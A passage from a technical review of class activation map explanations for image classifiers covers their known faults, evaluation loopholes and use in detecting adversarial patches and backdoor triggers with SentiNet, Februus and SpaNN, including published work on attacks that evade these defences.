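The error comes from the weighted sum. Suppose one activation map responds to fur, with a value of 3 at the upper animal, 0 in between and 3 at the lower animal. The class score is twice the upper value, and the lower value has no effect. The gradient is then (2, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages it to 2/3 and multiplies the whole map by that average, giving a heatmap of (2, 0, 2). Score-CAM shows the network both animals and gives the map a high weight because the network responds to the upper one, but that weight also applies to the lower one. Avoiding gradients doesn't help, because each map still gets a single weight,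 which applies equally to the parts that affect the score and the parts that don't.

HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps, so in this example it gives (6, 0, 0). *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raise the class score if only one fully connected layer follows the convolutional ones. But a cell can respond to parts of the image outside the patch it covers on the heatmap. In the blind network, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the picture dark, although the network was blind to only 24%. A sticker in the band between could change the prediction by affecting cells higher in the picture, and HiResCAM would show no heat on the sticker itself.

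Draelos and Carin also showed that HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM and CAM in a network with CAM's pooling layer. Such a network does apply one weight to a whole map. The fault therefore matters most for networks like VGG16, which can treat the same feature differently in different places. Taimeskhanov and colleagues forced a network to do this to an extreme degree, and their experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary VGG16 does it.

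Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same fault with a different test. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own set of class scores. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class, but neither could affect the other's score. When explaining the score for one, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM coloured both, but Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately, did not.

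A hot region therefore might have mattered to the model, but the heatmap doesn't prove that it did. If a photograph contains a toaster sticker and a shiny kettle that activates some of the same filters, both may light up for "toaster". Covering each in turn and running the model again would show which one affects the score. Occlusion, which works this way, did well in Rao and colleagues' test because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the score. They caution that in ordinary networks, the shape and position of the covering patch can also influence the output.

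### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the layer that produces the class scores and working back towards the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original at each step. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. If a heatmap hardly changes even when all the weights are random, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

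In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation carries the gradient back to the pixels, discarding negative values on the way, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Both produce crisp outlines of the object. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. A printed sticker has plenty of sharp edges, so these methods could outline it neatly even if it had no effect on the model's output.

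Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. When similarity was measured with SSIM, a common index of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's heatmaps on Inception v3 clustered with those of the two methods that failed. The same problem appears on transformers. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after the researchers randomised the whole network, which suggests almost no change. Yet the hottest tenths of the two heatmaps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

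Wang and colleagues say that Score-CAM passes the test. Their evidence is a row of heatmaps from progressively scrambled networks, with no similarity score. This evidence is weak because Adebayo and colleagues warned mainly against judging heatmaps by eye, although nothing suggests that Score-CAM would fail.

Passing the randomization test is necessary because a heatmap that ignores the weights can't explain them, but it isn't sufficient, since Grad-CAM passes and still colours the dead zone. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise scores extremely well, because the test gives high scores to any heatmap that changes, and new noise never resembles the noise before it.

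Binder and colleagues also found that a faithful method can score poorly on the randomisation test. Randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact, and if those layers don't respond to a region, the layers above them can't either. When they randomised VGG16 above its twelfth layer, the heatmap still marked the outline of a fish as relevant and the surface of a lake as irrelevant. Score-CAM has the same limit, because until the randomisation reaches the chosen layer, the method adds up the same activation maps and only the weights it gives them change. The test can rule out a method that ignores the model, but how much a heatmap changes is a poor basis for ranking the remaining methods.

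### An uninformative map with excellent scores

Average drop is the percentage by which the class score falls when the heatmap masks the image. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploited a simple loophole in this metric with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left pixel.

A 224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, and Fake-CAM leaves 50,175 of them untouched. If the model scores the original at 0.800, it might score the masked version at 0.799. The drop is

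$$\frac{\max(0,\ 0.800 - 0.799)}{0.800} = 0.125\%$$

A real heatmap that keeps a dog and dims the lawn around it removes some context, so the model's score might drop by 25%. The heatmap therefore rates worse than Fake-CAM, even though it explains the prediction better. Average increase, the share of images whose score rises, has a related weakness. Changing one corner pixel raises the score slightly about as often as it lowers it, so Fake-CAM should get nearly 50%.

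Poppi and colleagues ran the comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For VGG16 they found:

| Measure | Better when | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | lower | 0.15% | 66.42% | 26.13% |
| Average increase | higher | 45.51% | 5.92% | 24.75% |
| Insertion | higher | 35.70% | 19.56% | 47.00% |
| Deletion | lower | 32.87% | 11.12% | 9.52% |
| ADCC | higher | 0.01% | 53.52% | 81.66% |

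Fake-CAM even beats Grad-CAM on insertion. It ranks last only on deletion and on ADCC, the replacement metric that Poppi and colleagues propose. Wang and colleagues' own average-drop figures are less vulnerable to the trick because they blanked half of the pixels, so a map of ones would have lost half the picture.

ADCC combines average drop with two other quantities. Coherency is the correlation between a heatmap and the heatmap that the same method produces for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the total heat as a share of the maximum possible, so a map of ones has a complexity of 1. The combination is a harmonic mean:

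$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

A harmonic mean is small if any one of its terms is small. For Fake-CAM, 1 − complexity is 1/50,176, so the sum of the reciprocals exceeds 50,000 and the result is about 0.006%. For Score-CAM on VGG16, the three terms are 0.938, 0.797 and 0.739, which give 0.817. By this measure, Score-CAM still scores higher than Grad-CAM on VGG16 and on three ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, but Grad-CAM scores higher on both ResNeXt models, a later variant of ResNet.

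ADCC also has a loophole. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by 0.5 mostly lowers its contrast, so a network can still recognise the object. HalfCAM has a coherency of 1 because it is the same for every image, and its complexity is 0.5. If the average drop were 10%, its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73, which is higher than Grad-CAM's score in the table. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM scored about as well as real methods.

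The proposed measure, ARCC, replaces average drop with a test called ROAD. ROAD removes the most important pixels from one copy of the image and the least important from another, fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings, and compares the class scores for the two copies. HalfCAM gives nearly all pixels the same value, so the order of removal is arbitrary. The two scores are therefore similar, and ROAD contributes a value near zero to the harmonic mean.

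Domeniconi and colleagues tested which measures are reliable by making images with a known answer. They placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same range of backgrounds for every class so that only the shape could reveal the class. Planting a trigger in the training data serves the same purpose. Across ten explanation methods, including Score-CAM, ARCC tracked the true answer best of all the measures and average drop tracked it worst.

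Researchers still use the older measures. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and then relies mainly on average increase, ADCC and a third score based on confidence drops. Anyone choosing a heatmap for security work should give little weight to a new method's lead if it is on average drop alone.

### Where heatmaps do well

Other results are encouraging, some of them from the same experiments. Before disconnecting the photographs in their grids, Rao and colleagues showed ordinary networks whole grids of four photographs, each from a different class. Grad-CAM at the last layer concentrated its heat well on the photograph of the target class. An image of a dog with a toaster sticker is more like these grids than like an image of two animals of one class, because the sticker and the dog largely activate different filters.

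Deletion and insertion tests with a random control give more direct evidence. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) removed pixels from 200 test images in the order of a Grad-CAM heatmap. The area under the probability curve was 0.081, against 0.211 when pixels were removed at random. When pixels were restored to a blurred image, the area was 0.888 in heatmap order and 0.605 at random. The network depended on the hot regions more than on an average region of the same size.

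The margin over random order can be much narrower. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes the same kind of test on photographs of diseased leaves, where two CAM methods scored 0.932 and 0.925 on insertion and random order scored 0.902. When a leaf fills the frame, almost any small set of pixels contains some of the evidence, so a score of 0.932 would be misleading without the random score for comparison.

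Removal tests feed the model pictures unlike any it has seen, so a fall in the score may partly reflect the strangeness of the picture, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out. The tests also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method that one faithfulness measure ranked highest was often the one that another ranked lowest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight measures and attributes the disagreement partly to the concept of faithfulness, which it argues leaves open choices that differ from measure to measure. For example, one measure checks whether the values in a heatmap predict the size of each change in score, while deletion uses only the order of the values.

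A defender can partly avoid this disagreement by covering the region the heatmap highlights and running the model again to test whether it used that region in that particular image.

### Transformers and other recent networks

Researchers apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer by arranging the image tokens of a late layer back into a grid and treating each component of their vectors as an activation map. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that even the original CAM formula applies unchanged if the transformer averages its tokens before classifying. Many transformers instead classify from one extra token that collects information from all the others, so positions in the grid are less directly linked to the class score.

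*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, from a convolutional one to several transformer designs. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. CAM methods came first on convolutional networks and most transformers on a test of whether the heat fell inside a box around the object, but they did badly on transformers with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Checks against pixel-level outlines of the objects showed that most of this lead came from scores bunching near the top of the box measure. The benchmark covers Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ but not Score-CAM, so it provides no direct evidence on whether Score-CAM is reliable on these models.

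Other comparisons on transformers have had conflicting results. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compares CAM methods adapted to attention with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information reaches the output. The researchers removed image patches one at a time and measured the difference between the results of removing the least important patches first and the most important first. The two CAM methods did better on ImageNet, scoring 0.37 and 0.38 against 0.27 for rollout. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found the opposite for ordinary Grad-CAM in a part-convolutional, part-transformer network that outlines foot ulcers. Grad-CAM's heatmaps lined up better with the wound, but rollout was slightly more faithful in removal tests. A heatmap can therefore mark the right object more closely than another and still show less accurately what the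 network used.

The recent evidence on Score-CAM is mostly visual. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), its heatmaps generally covered the main object on DenseNet121, a convolutional network, but spread over sky, water and foliage on a transformer. This evidence is weak because the researchers chose the pictures and were presenting a rival method. The spread does fit the way Score-CAM uses softmax, which lets hundreds of irrelevant maps outweigh a few relevant ones.

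*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examines networks that sort defects on silicon wafers into nine classes, and reports a different failure in one of them, a convolutional ResNet18 with an added attention module. Grad-CAM put nearly the same red blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. When the heatmaps were laid over the photographs, most of the apparent difference between classes came from the wafers showing through the colour. An investigator with a single suspicious image could easily mistake such a blob for a trigger. The same model's heatmaps for a few clean images would reveal the mistake, because the blob would appear in those too.

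## SentiNet's test for stickers and triggers

A bright region in a heatmap can come from a fault in the network, like the red blob on the wafers, or from an ordinary object, like the dog in an unaltered photograph. Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to tell such regions apart from stickers and triggers. It cuts the bright region out of the suspect image, pastes it onto other images and counts how many of them the model then assigns to the suspect image's class. The toaster sticker makes the model classify most photographs as "toaster", but a small piece of a dog pasted onto a photograph of a bus rarely makes the model classify it as "dog".

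SentiNet is designed to detect patterns that occupy one small, connected area and work on many different images, such as adversarial patches and the triggers of many backdoors. The defender needs the model and a set of clean images, but doesn't need examples of attacks or knowledge of how the attacker made the pattern.

### The procedure

For a suspect image, SentiNet works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and note the predicted class.
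2. Divide the image into segments, run the model on each segment and keep the two most confident classes other than the predicted one.
3. Draw a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and for each of the two proposed classes. Cut each heatmap at 15% of its maximum to get a mask.
4. Subtract each proposed class's mask from the predicted class's mask. The results, together with the original mask, are the candidate regions.
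5. Cut each candidate region out of the suspect image, paste it onto clean images and count how many the model now assigns to the suspect image's predicted class.
6. Paste a region of the same shape onto the same clean images, filled this time with an inert pattern such as random noise, and record the model's average confidence.
7. Compare the two numbers with a boundary fitted to clean images, and flag the suspect image if it falls outside.

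The segments in step 2 come from selective search, an algorithm that uses edges and patterns to find areas likely to be objects. Chou and colleagues recommend setting the number of proposed classes slightly above the usual number in an image, and they chose two because ImageNet photographs contain about 1.5.

SentiNet subtracts one mask from another because a heatmap can cover more than the trigger. In one example, a face-recognition model responds to a trigger in the corner of a photograph, and the heatmap for the predicted person covers both the trigger and the real face. The heatmap for another proposed class also covers the face. Removing the area the two masks share leaves a region that matches the trigger much more closely. Without this step, SentiNet would paste a whole face over other people's faces, which would provide little evidence about the trigger.

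Steps 5 and 6 need 600 model runs for three candidate regions and 100 clean images. Only step 3 uses a heatmap method, so Score-CAM could replace Grad-CAM there. The swap would add about 500 runs on VGG16 without making the masks finer.

### Why the region has to be pasted elsewhere

Covering a bright region and rerunning the model is a good check on the heatmap, but it can't distinguish a sticker from an ordinary object. The "toaster" prediction disappears when the sticker is covered, just as "dog" does when someone covers the dog in a normal photograph.

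SentiNet pastes the region into other images to test whether it has the same effect there, as a reusable patch must. Chou and colleagues therefore expect stronger attacks to be easier to detect. They expect this to help most with printed patches, which must also work when lighting and viewpoint change.

Counting changed predictions is not enough, because a large region can change a prediction just by covering the original object. A photograph of a dog that fills most of the frame will cover nearly anything it is pasted onto, and the model will correctly predict "dog". The inert pattern measures this effect by filling the region with noise, which has no content that the model recognises. If confidence stays high, the region is too small to hide the original object. If confidence collapses, the region changes predictions by covering the object.

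The table shows how the two numbers work together. The values are invented for illustration.

| Region cut from the suspect image | Clean images that change to its class | Average confidence with noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster sticker | 95 of 100 | 0.85 | flagged |
| Dog's ear | 3 of 100 | 0.85 | passed |
| Dog filling most of the frame | 80 of 100 | 0.20 | passed |

Attacks produce high values for both numbers. To set the boundary between attacks and clean images, SentiNet puts clean images through the same steps and plots the two numbers for each. It divides the plot into intervals, takes the most extreme clean point in each, and fits a smooth curve to these points. Some clean images fall outside the curve, so the system allows a margin based on their distance from it. The boundary comes from clean images alone, so the defender doesn't have to guess what an attack will look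 like.

An alarm therefore means that a small region has an abnormally strong effect on the model. This is close to proof of tampering, but an unaltered object could in principle have an equally strong effect. The test also misses altered regions that have an ordinary effect.

The mask doesn't have to match the sticker exactly for the test to work. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, rebuilt SentiNet's steps for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the threshold for the mask. With ordinary backdoors, the overlap between mask and trigger fell from 0.65 at a threshold of 15% to 0.37 at 55%. Yet a classifier that used SentiNet's two numbers separated altered from clean images with 99.3% accuracy at both thresholds, and its accuracy never fell below 97% at any threshold. They trained this classifier on both altered and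 clean images, which makes the task easier than SentiNet's, where the defender has only clean images.

### Four experiments

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three models that other researchers had released, two of them with backdoors.

The first model was a VGG16 network for recognising faces. Its makers had edited the weights so that a small square pattern in the bottom-right corner made the model identify anyone as "A.J. Buckley". Chou and colleagues added the pattern to 400 photographs of faces. The second was a Faster R-CNN network, which finds and classifies objects, used here for road signs. Its training data had been doctored with the yellow flower. They cropped 145 photographs to the stop sign and placed the flower just below the word "stop". The third was an ordinary VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They attacked it by placing the toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of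 each image, at random positions in 400 photographs.

They also printed the toaster patch and filmed a banana with and without it, changing the positions and angles. VGG16 recognised the banana in all 610 clean frames and misclassified all 541 frames with the patch.

| Attack | Altered images | Fooled the model | Detected | Detection rate | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
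| Trigger in face photographs | 400 | 368 | 365 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower on stop signs | 145 | 134 | 114 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Toaster patch on ImageNet photographs | 400 | 338 | 333 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed toaster patch on video | 541 | 541 | 507 | 93.7% | 9.8% |

All the detection rates count only images that fooled the model, so the rate for stop signs leaves out 11 signs that the model still recognised despite the flower. SentiNet focuses on the predicted class, so it won't necessarily examine a sticker that failed to change the prediction. Chou and colleagues suggest that it could also examine the runner-up classes, which might catch failed attempts while an attacker is still experimenting.

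SentiNet's results were strongest for faces. Only one of 400 clean photographs set off a false alarm when the inert pattern was noise, and two did when it was a checkerboard. Detection was the same with both patterns. The trigger was also the easiest to isolate, because it was always in the same corner, away from the face.

SentiNet did much worse on road signs. It wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs and missed 20 of the 134 signs that fooled the model. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM used a 12-by-12 grid in this network and a 16-by-16 grid in the face network, so each cell covered nearly 1.8 times as large a share of the image. The masks then included parts of the sign around the flower, which made both of SentiNet's measurements less clear. That explanation fits what is known about coarse grids, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grid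 size, because the road-sign model also differed in its design, training data and trigger. The sample is also small. With 134 images, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 90%.

The video is the most realistic test, since the camera introduced blur, glare and changes of angle that a digitally pasted patch doesn't have. SentiNet did somewhat worse on the video than on the digital version, and false alarms doubled. The video's 541 frames are also weaker evidence than 541 separate scenes would be, because they all show the same patch beside the same banana.

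With a camera, a system can wait for more frames instead of relying on a single photograph. Chou and colleagues took a majority vote over every ten frames, which removed all the errors in their film. SentiNet then passed the whole clean video and rejected the whole attacked one.

### Running time

Chou and colleagues report a running time of about 2.5 seconds per image, which they consider acceptable for face recognition but too slow for driving. Selective search takes about 2 seconds and Grad-CAM takes 0.4. They counted only 0.1 seconds for running the model on the pasted images because they expected better code to achieve that, but this step took 2.5 seconds in their own software. The version they tested therefore took closer to 5 seconds per image.

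Chou and colleagues decided against using neural networks to segment images. These networks can segment an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but an attacker can manipulate the segments they produce, which would give the defence a new weak point.

### How many alarms are real

Most systems see far more clean images than altered ones. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 carries a patch that fools the model, and that SentiNet performs as it did on ImageNet, with 98.5% detection and 4.8% false alarms. The probability that a flagged image is really altered is

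$$\frac{0.985 \times 0.001}{0.985 \times 0.001 + 0.048 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

If 100 of 100,000 images are altered, SentiNet would catch 98 or 99 of them but also flag about 4,800 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 2% of its alarms would be real, so someone checking them by hand would go through about 49 false alarms for each altered image found.

The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising detection to 100% would leave the share of alarms that are real at 2%. With the rates from the face experiment, about 28% of alarms would be real, although a single false alarm in 400 photographs is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With the road-sign rates, 0.6% of alarms would be real.

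The share of altered images matters just as much. If an investigator already suspects a batch of photographs, and 1 in 10 is altered, about 70% of the alarms would be real at the ImageNet rates. An alarm from SentiNet is therefore much more informative about an image that someone already suspects than about one picked from ordinary traffic.

SentiNet's passes are more reliable than its alarms. In the example with 100,000 images, it passes about 95,000 clean images and one or two altered ones, so the chance that a passed image carries a working patch is about 1 in 63,000. This assumes that the attacks resemble those in the experiment. SentiNet could therefore serve as a first filter, with a slower check or a person examining the 5% of images that it flags.

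### Patches that the test can miss

Guo and colleagues observe that a backdoor defence usually works well only under a specific threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. SentiNet relies on the pattern being small, in one piece and reusable, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the pattern lacks any of these properties.

The noise measurement is unreliable for large patches. As a patch grows, noise of the same shape covers more of each clean image and lowers the model's confidence, so the patch looks more like an ordinary object that fills the frame. In SentiNet's tests, patches covering more than about 35% of the image could fall on the safe side of the boundary while still fooling the model 90% of the time. It isn't obvious that every such case should count as an attack, since a large enough picture of a real toaster also makes the model answer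 "toaster", and that answer is arguably right.

Pasting removes false alarms about harmless objects, but it can also clear a patch made for one particular image, which is a more serious gap. The attacker optimises such a patch against a single photograph, so it may have little effect on others. The ordinary patches that Subramanya and colleagues used were of this kind. Grad-CAM highlighted them strongly, so an investigator would see them plainly in the heatmap, but SentiNet's count might be low.

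Patterns scattered over several places are difficult for a different reason. The mask has to include all the pieces for the pasted region to have its full effect. SentiNet handled two copies of the toaster patch, but each copy works alone, so this is little evidence that it can handle pieces that work only together. Chou and colleagues suggest that finer heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM++ might help. Faint perturbations over the whole image are outside SentiNet's scope because there is no region to cut out.

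### Februus, which repaints the region

A self-driving car that rejects an image still has to determine whether the sign ahead is a stop sign. For such cases, *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) proposed removing the suspect region from every image, without first deciding whether the image was altered.

Februus draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and replaces the most influential region with a grey box. A second network then fills the box by plausibly extending the surroundings, and the original model classifies the repaired picture. If the box covered a flower on a stop sign, the model now receives a picture of a stop sign without the flower.

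The repainting network learns from clean, unlabelled images with boxes of random size and position blanked out. During training, two other networks learn to distinguish its output from real photographs, one using the whole picture and the other using the repaired patch. Repainting is necessary because grey boxes alone lowered the model's accuracy by as much as 10%. The defender sets the size of the removed region once for each task, choosing the largest size that keeps the loss of accuracy below 2%.

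Doan and colleagues tested Februus on backdoored models for four tasks. The triggers were a flower, a sticky note, a flag badge on a shirt and a facial tattoo, all added digitally.

| Task | Attack success without Februus | Attack success with Februus | Accuracy on clean images without Februus | Accuracy on clean images with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
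| German road signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

These results are good evidence that Grad-CAM found the triggers, because an attack would have kept working if the removed region had not covered its trigger. Februus also deals with false alarms differently, without anyone having to review thousands of flagged images. It removes part of every clean image, usually part of the object itself, but the model still recognises nearly all of these images from what remains. Accuracy falls by at most 1.65 percentage points.

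Februus is also fast, taking 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues measured about 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same task. Chou and colleagues had estimated only 2.5 seconds, so SentiNet's speed evidently depends heavily on the task and the software.

Februus does not say whether anyone tampered with the image. An investigator could test for this by comparing the model's predictions before and after the repair. The prediction nearly always changes with these triggers but usually should not change on a clean image. The investigator could also look at the removed region and run SentiNet's pasting test on it.

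Large triggers are a problem for Februus because they leave a large hole to fill. With a sticky note covering a quarter of a German road sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because removing the trigger also removed much of the sign.

Februus worked less well against a partial backdoor, in which the trigger works only on images from certain classes. Doan and colleagues planted one meant to work on 50 of the 170 people in the face data. Februus lowered the trigger's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and removing larger regions would have lowered it further but also reduced accuracy. A partial backdoor should also weaken SentiNet's test. Because the trigger succeeded at most 17.7% of the time on the other 120 people, pasting it onto 100 faces drawn evenly from all 170 would change roughly 30 to 40 predictions instead of nearly all of them.

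### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the alteration to evade it. Chou and colleagues tried such attacks on their own system. At most about 10% of their patches both fooled the model and had less than half their area covered by the heatmap's region. Patches that were better hidden were generally worse at fooling the model, and they concluded that attacking Grad-CAM would bring little advantage.

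Doan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Februus. In their tests, attempts to hide a trigger from Grad-CAM either barely changed the heatmap or weakened the attack, and some left the model with suspiciously low confidence.

Both results come from researchers testing their own defences, and the failure of one attack doesn't rule out the success of another. Other researchers' attacks have worked better. Subramanya and colleagues made patches that fool a classifier while Grad-CAM barely highlights them, though these patches succeed less often than ordinary ones. Noppel and colleagues found that someone who tampers with a model can also keep its trigger out of the heatmap. This cut the accuracy of a SentiNet-style classifier from 97% or more to at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

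Despite these findings, an alarm from SentiNet is still meaningful, because a small region that changes the prediction for 95 of 100 clean images is dangerous whatever the attacker knew. But the findings make a pass much less valuable, since SentiNet can only test regions that the heatmap highlights. The estimate of 1 in 63,000 for a passed image holds for attackers who ignore the defence, and nobody has a comparable figure for attackers who take it into account.

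SentiNet's test is harder to trust when the model itself may have been tampered with, because the heatmap is computed from that model's activations and gradients. An attacker who could plant a backdoor may also have been able to influence those values. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanation methods, that Februus has the same weakness.

### Comparing several heatmap methods

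In response, Noppel and colleagues suggest using several heatmap methods and looking for a consensus. They found that a model tampered with to mislead one method generally did not mislead the others. If Grad-CAM highlights a dog's head and an unrelated method highlights a square in the corner, the disagreement is a reason to examine the square.

Rieger and Hansen (2020) had already tested this idea in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. They averaged the heatmaps of several methods on ImageNet photographs that an attacker had altered to distort the explanation. The average was harder to manipulate than any single method's heatmap, even when the attacker knew the model's weights and which methods the defender was using. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, reproduces an example in which the attacker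 changed a Guided Backpropagation heatmap, but the average heatmap of three other methods was less affected.

For tampered models the evidence is mixed. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) reports that altered images transfer poorly from one heatmap method to another, but cites earlier work in which changes to a network's weights affected every method considered. Noppel and colleagues saw only a mild tendency for the effects of tampering to carry over between Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance scores back through the network. They did not try to mislead several methods at once, but thought it possible.

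In their review, Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that combining heatmap methods is more robust because a manipulation that fools one method seldom fools another. The exceptions are methods from the same family and attacks designed to fool several methods at once. The first exception rules out pairing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, because both use the same activation maps, and an attack that keeps a trigger out of those maps would hide it from both.

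The patches that Subramanya and colleagues made to escape Grad-CAM also misled occlusion heatmaps, even though occlusion uses neither activation maps nor gradients and so looks like a better second check. A defender therefore can't assume that two methods will miss different patches just because they work on different principles.

Combining methods doesn't always give a better heatmap. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) combined ten methods on ImageNet photographs and medical images, using plain averages and several voting rules. When they masked the 20 most important patches of each ImageNet photograph, the best single method scored 0.34 and the plain average 0.37, where lower is better. Voting helped when they first selected methods whose rankings differed from the combined ranking in the way the voting rule assumes. The best of these combinations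 scored 0.30.

That comparison is a little unfair to the combinations, because the defender doesn't know beforehand which single method will work best. It also involved random noise and no attacker, and none of the ten methods belonged to the CAM family. It does show that adding poor methods to an average can make the average worse. The ten included Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test.

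Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, count at least 150 explanation methods and note that a defender could choose among them at random, forcing an attacker to guess which one to mislead. Their own experiments instead strengthened the model through adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. They tested this with Grad-CAM, which they describe as particularly vulnerable. Ordinary adversarial training protected the heatmaps very well and outperformed defences designed for the purpose. But the techniques they tested lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 22 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for Februus.

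Adversarial training also requires control over the model's training, so it can't protect someone who receives a finished model that already has a backdoor. For that situation, Noppel and Wressnegger point to existing methods that remove backdoors by pruning the network and training it further on clean data. They expect these methods to also remove backdoors that mislead heatmaps, but knew of no study that had tested this.

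## SpaNN's search for several patches at once

SentiNet looks for a single connected pattern and cuts every heatmap at the same threshold, 15% of its maximum. Many later detectors have one or both of these limits, which attackers can exploit. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a patch. They attacked ResNet-50, a common classifier, with patches covering 1,024 pixels in total. One patch fooled it on 89.6% of ImageNet photographs, two half-size patches on 94.3% and four quarter-size patches on 98.5%.

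Themis, an earlier detector, has both limits. It takes the output of the model's first convolutional layer, keeps the cells above a fixed fraction of the maximum, and slides a window over the result. Wherever the kept cells fill most of the window, Themis covers that part of the image and runs the model again. If the output changes, it raises an alarm. When there are two patches, covering one may not change the output, because the other still fools the model. In Byrd Victorica and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the accuracy of Themis fell from 97.7% with one patch to 63.9% with two.

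### Why one threshold is not enough

This example uses a row of seven heatmap cells from each of two images, with invented values. Each row crosses two patches with a gap between them.

- Image A: 1, 10, 9, 3, 5, 5, 1
- Image B: 1, 10, 10, 5, 9, 9, 1

| Threshold | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the maximum | patches merged into one block | patches merged into one block |
| 40% of the maximum | two separate patches | patches merged into one block |
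| 60% of the maximum | weaker patch lost | two separate patches |

The gap in image B is as hot as the weaker patch in image A, so no single threshold separates the patches in both images. The best threshold also varies with the model and the dataset. A fixed threshold also helps an adaptive attacker, who only has to make the altered image look normal at that threshold.

### How SpaNN works

SpaNN uses many thresholds and examines how the hot area changes from one to the next. For each image, it works as follows:

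1. Run the model and add up all the activation maps of an early layer, cell by cell, to get a single grid *M*.
2. Cut *M* at 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of its maximum in steps of 5%. Each cut marks the cells that reach the threshold as hot.
3. Group the hot cells in each cut with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. It joins cells that touch along an edge and discards isolated ones. Fewer than four adjacent cells don't count as a cluster.
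4. Record four numbers for each cut: how many cells are hot, how many clusters they form, the average distance between cells in the same cluster, and how much this distance varies between clusters.
5. Arrange the 80 numbers as four curves, one for each kind of number, and rescale them to lie between −1 and 1.
6. Feed the curves to a small neural network, which produces a score between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen cut-off raises the alarm.

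In the notation used for CAM,

$$M = \sum_k A^k, \qquad B_\beta(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(x,y) \ge \beta \max M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

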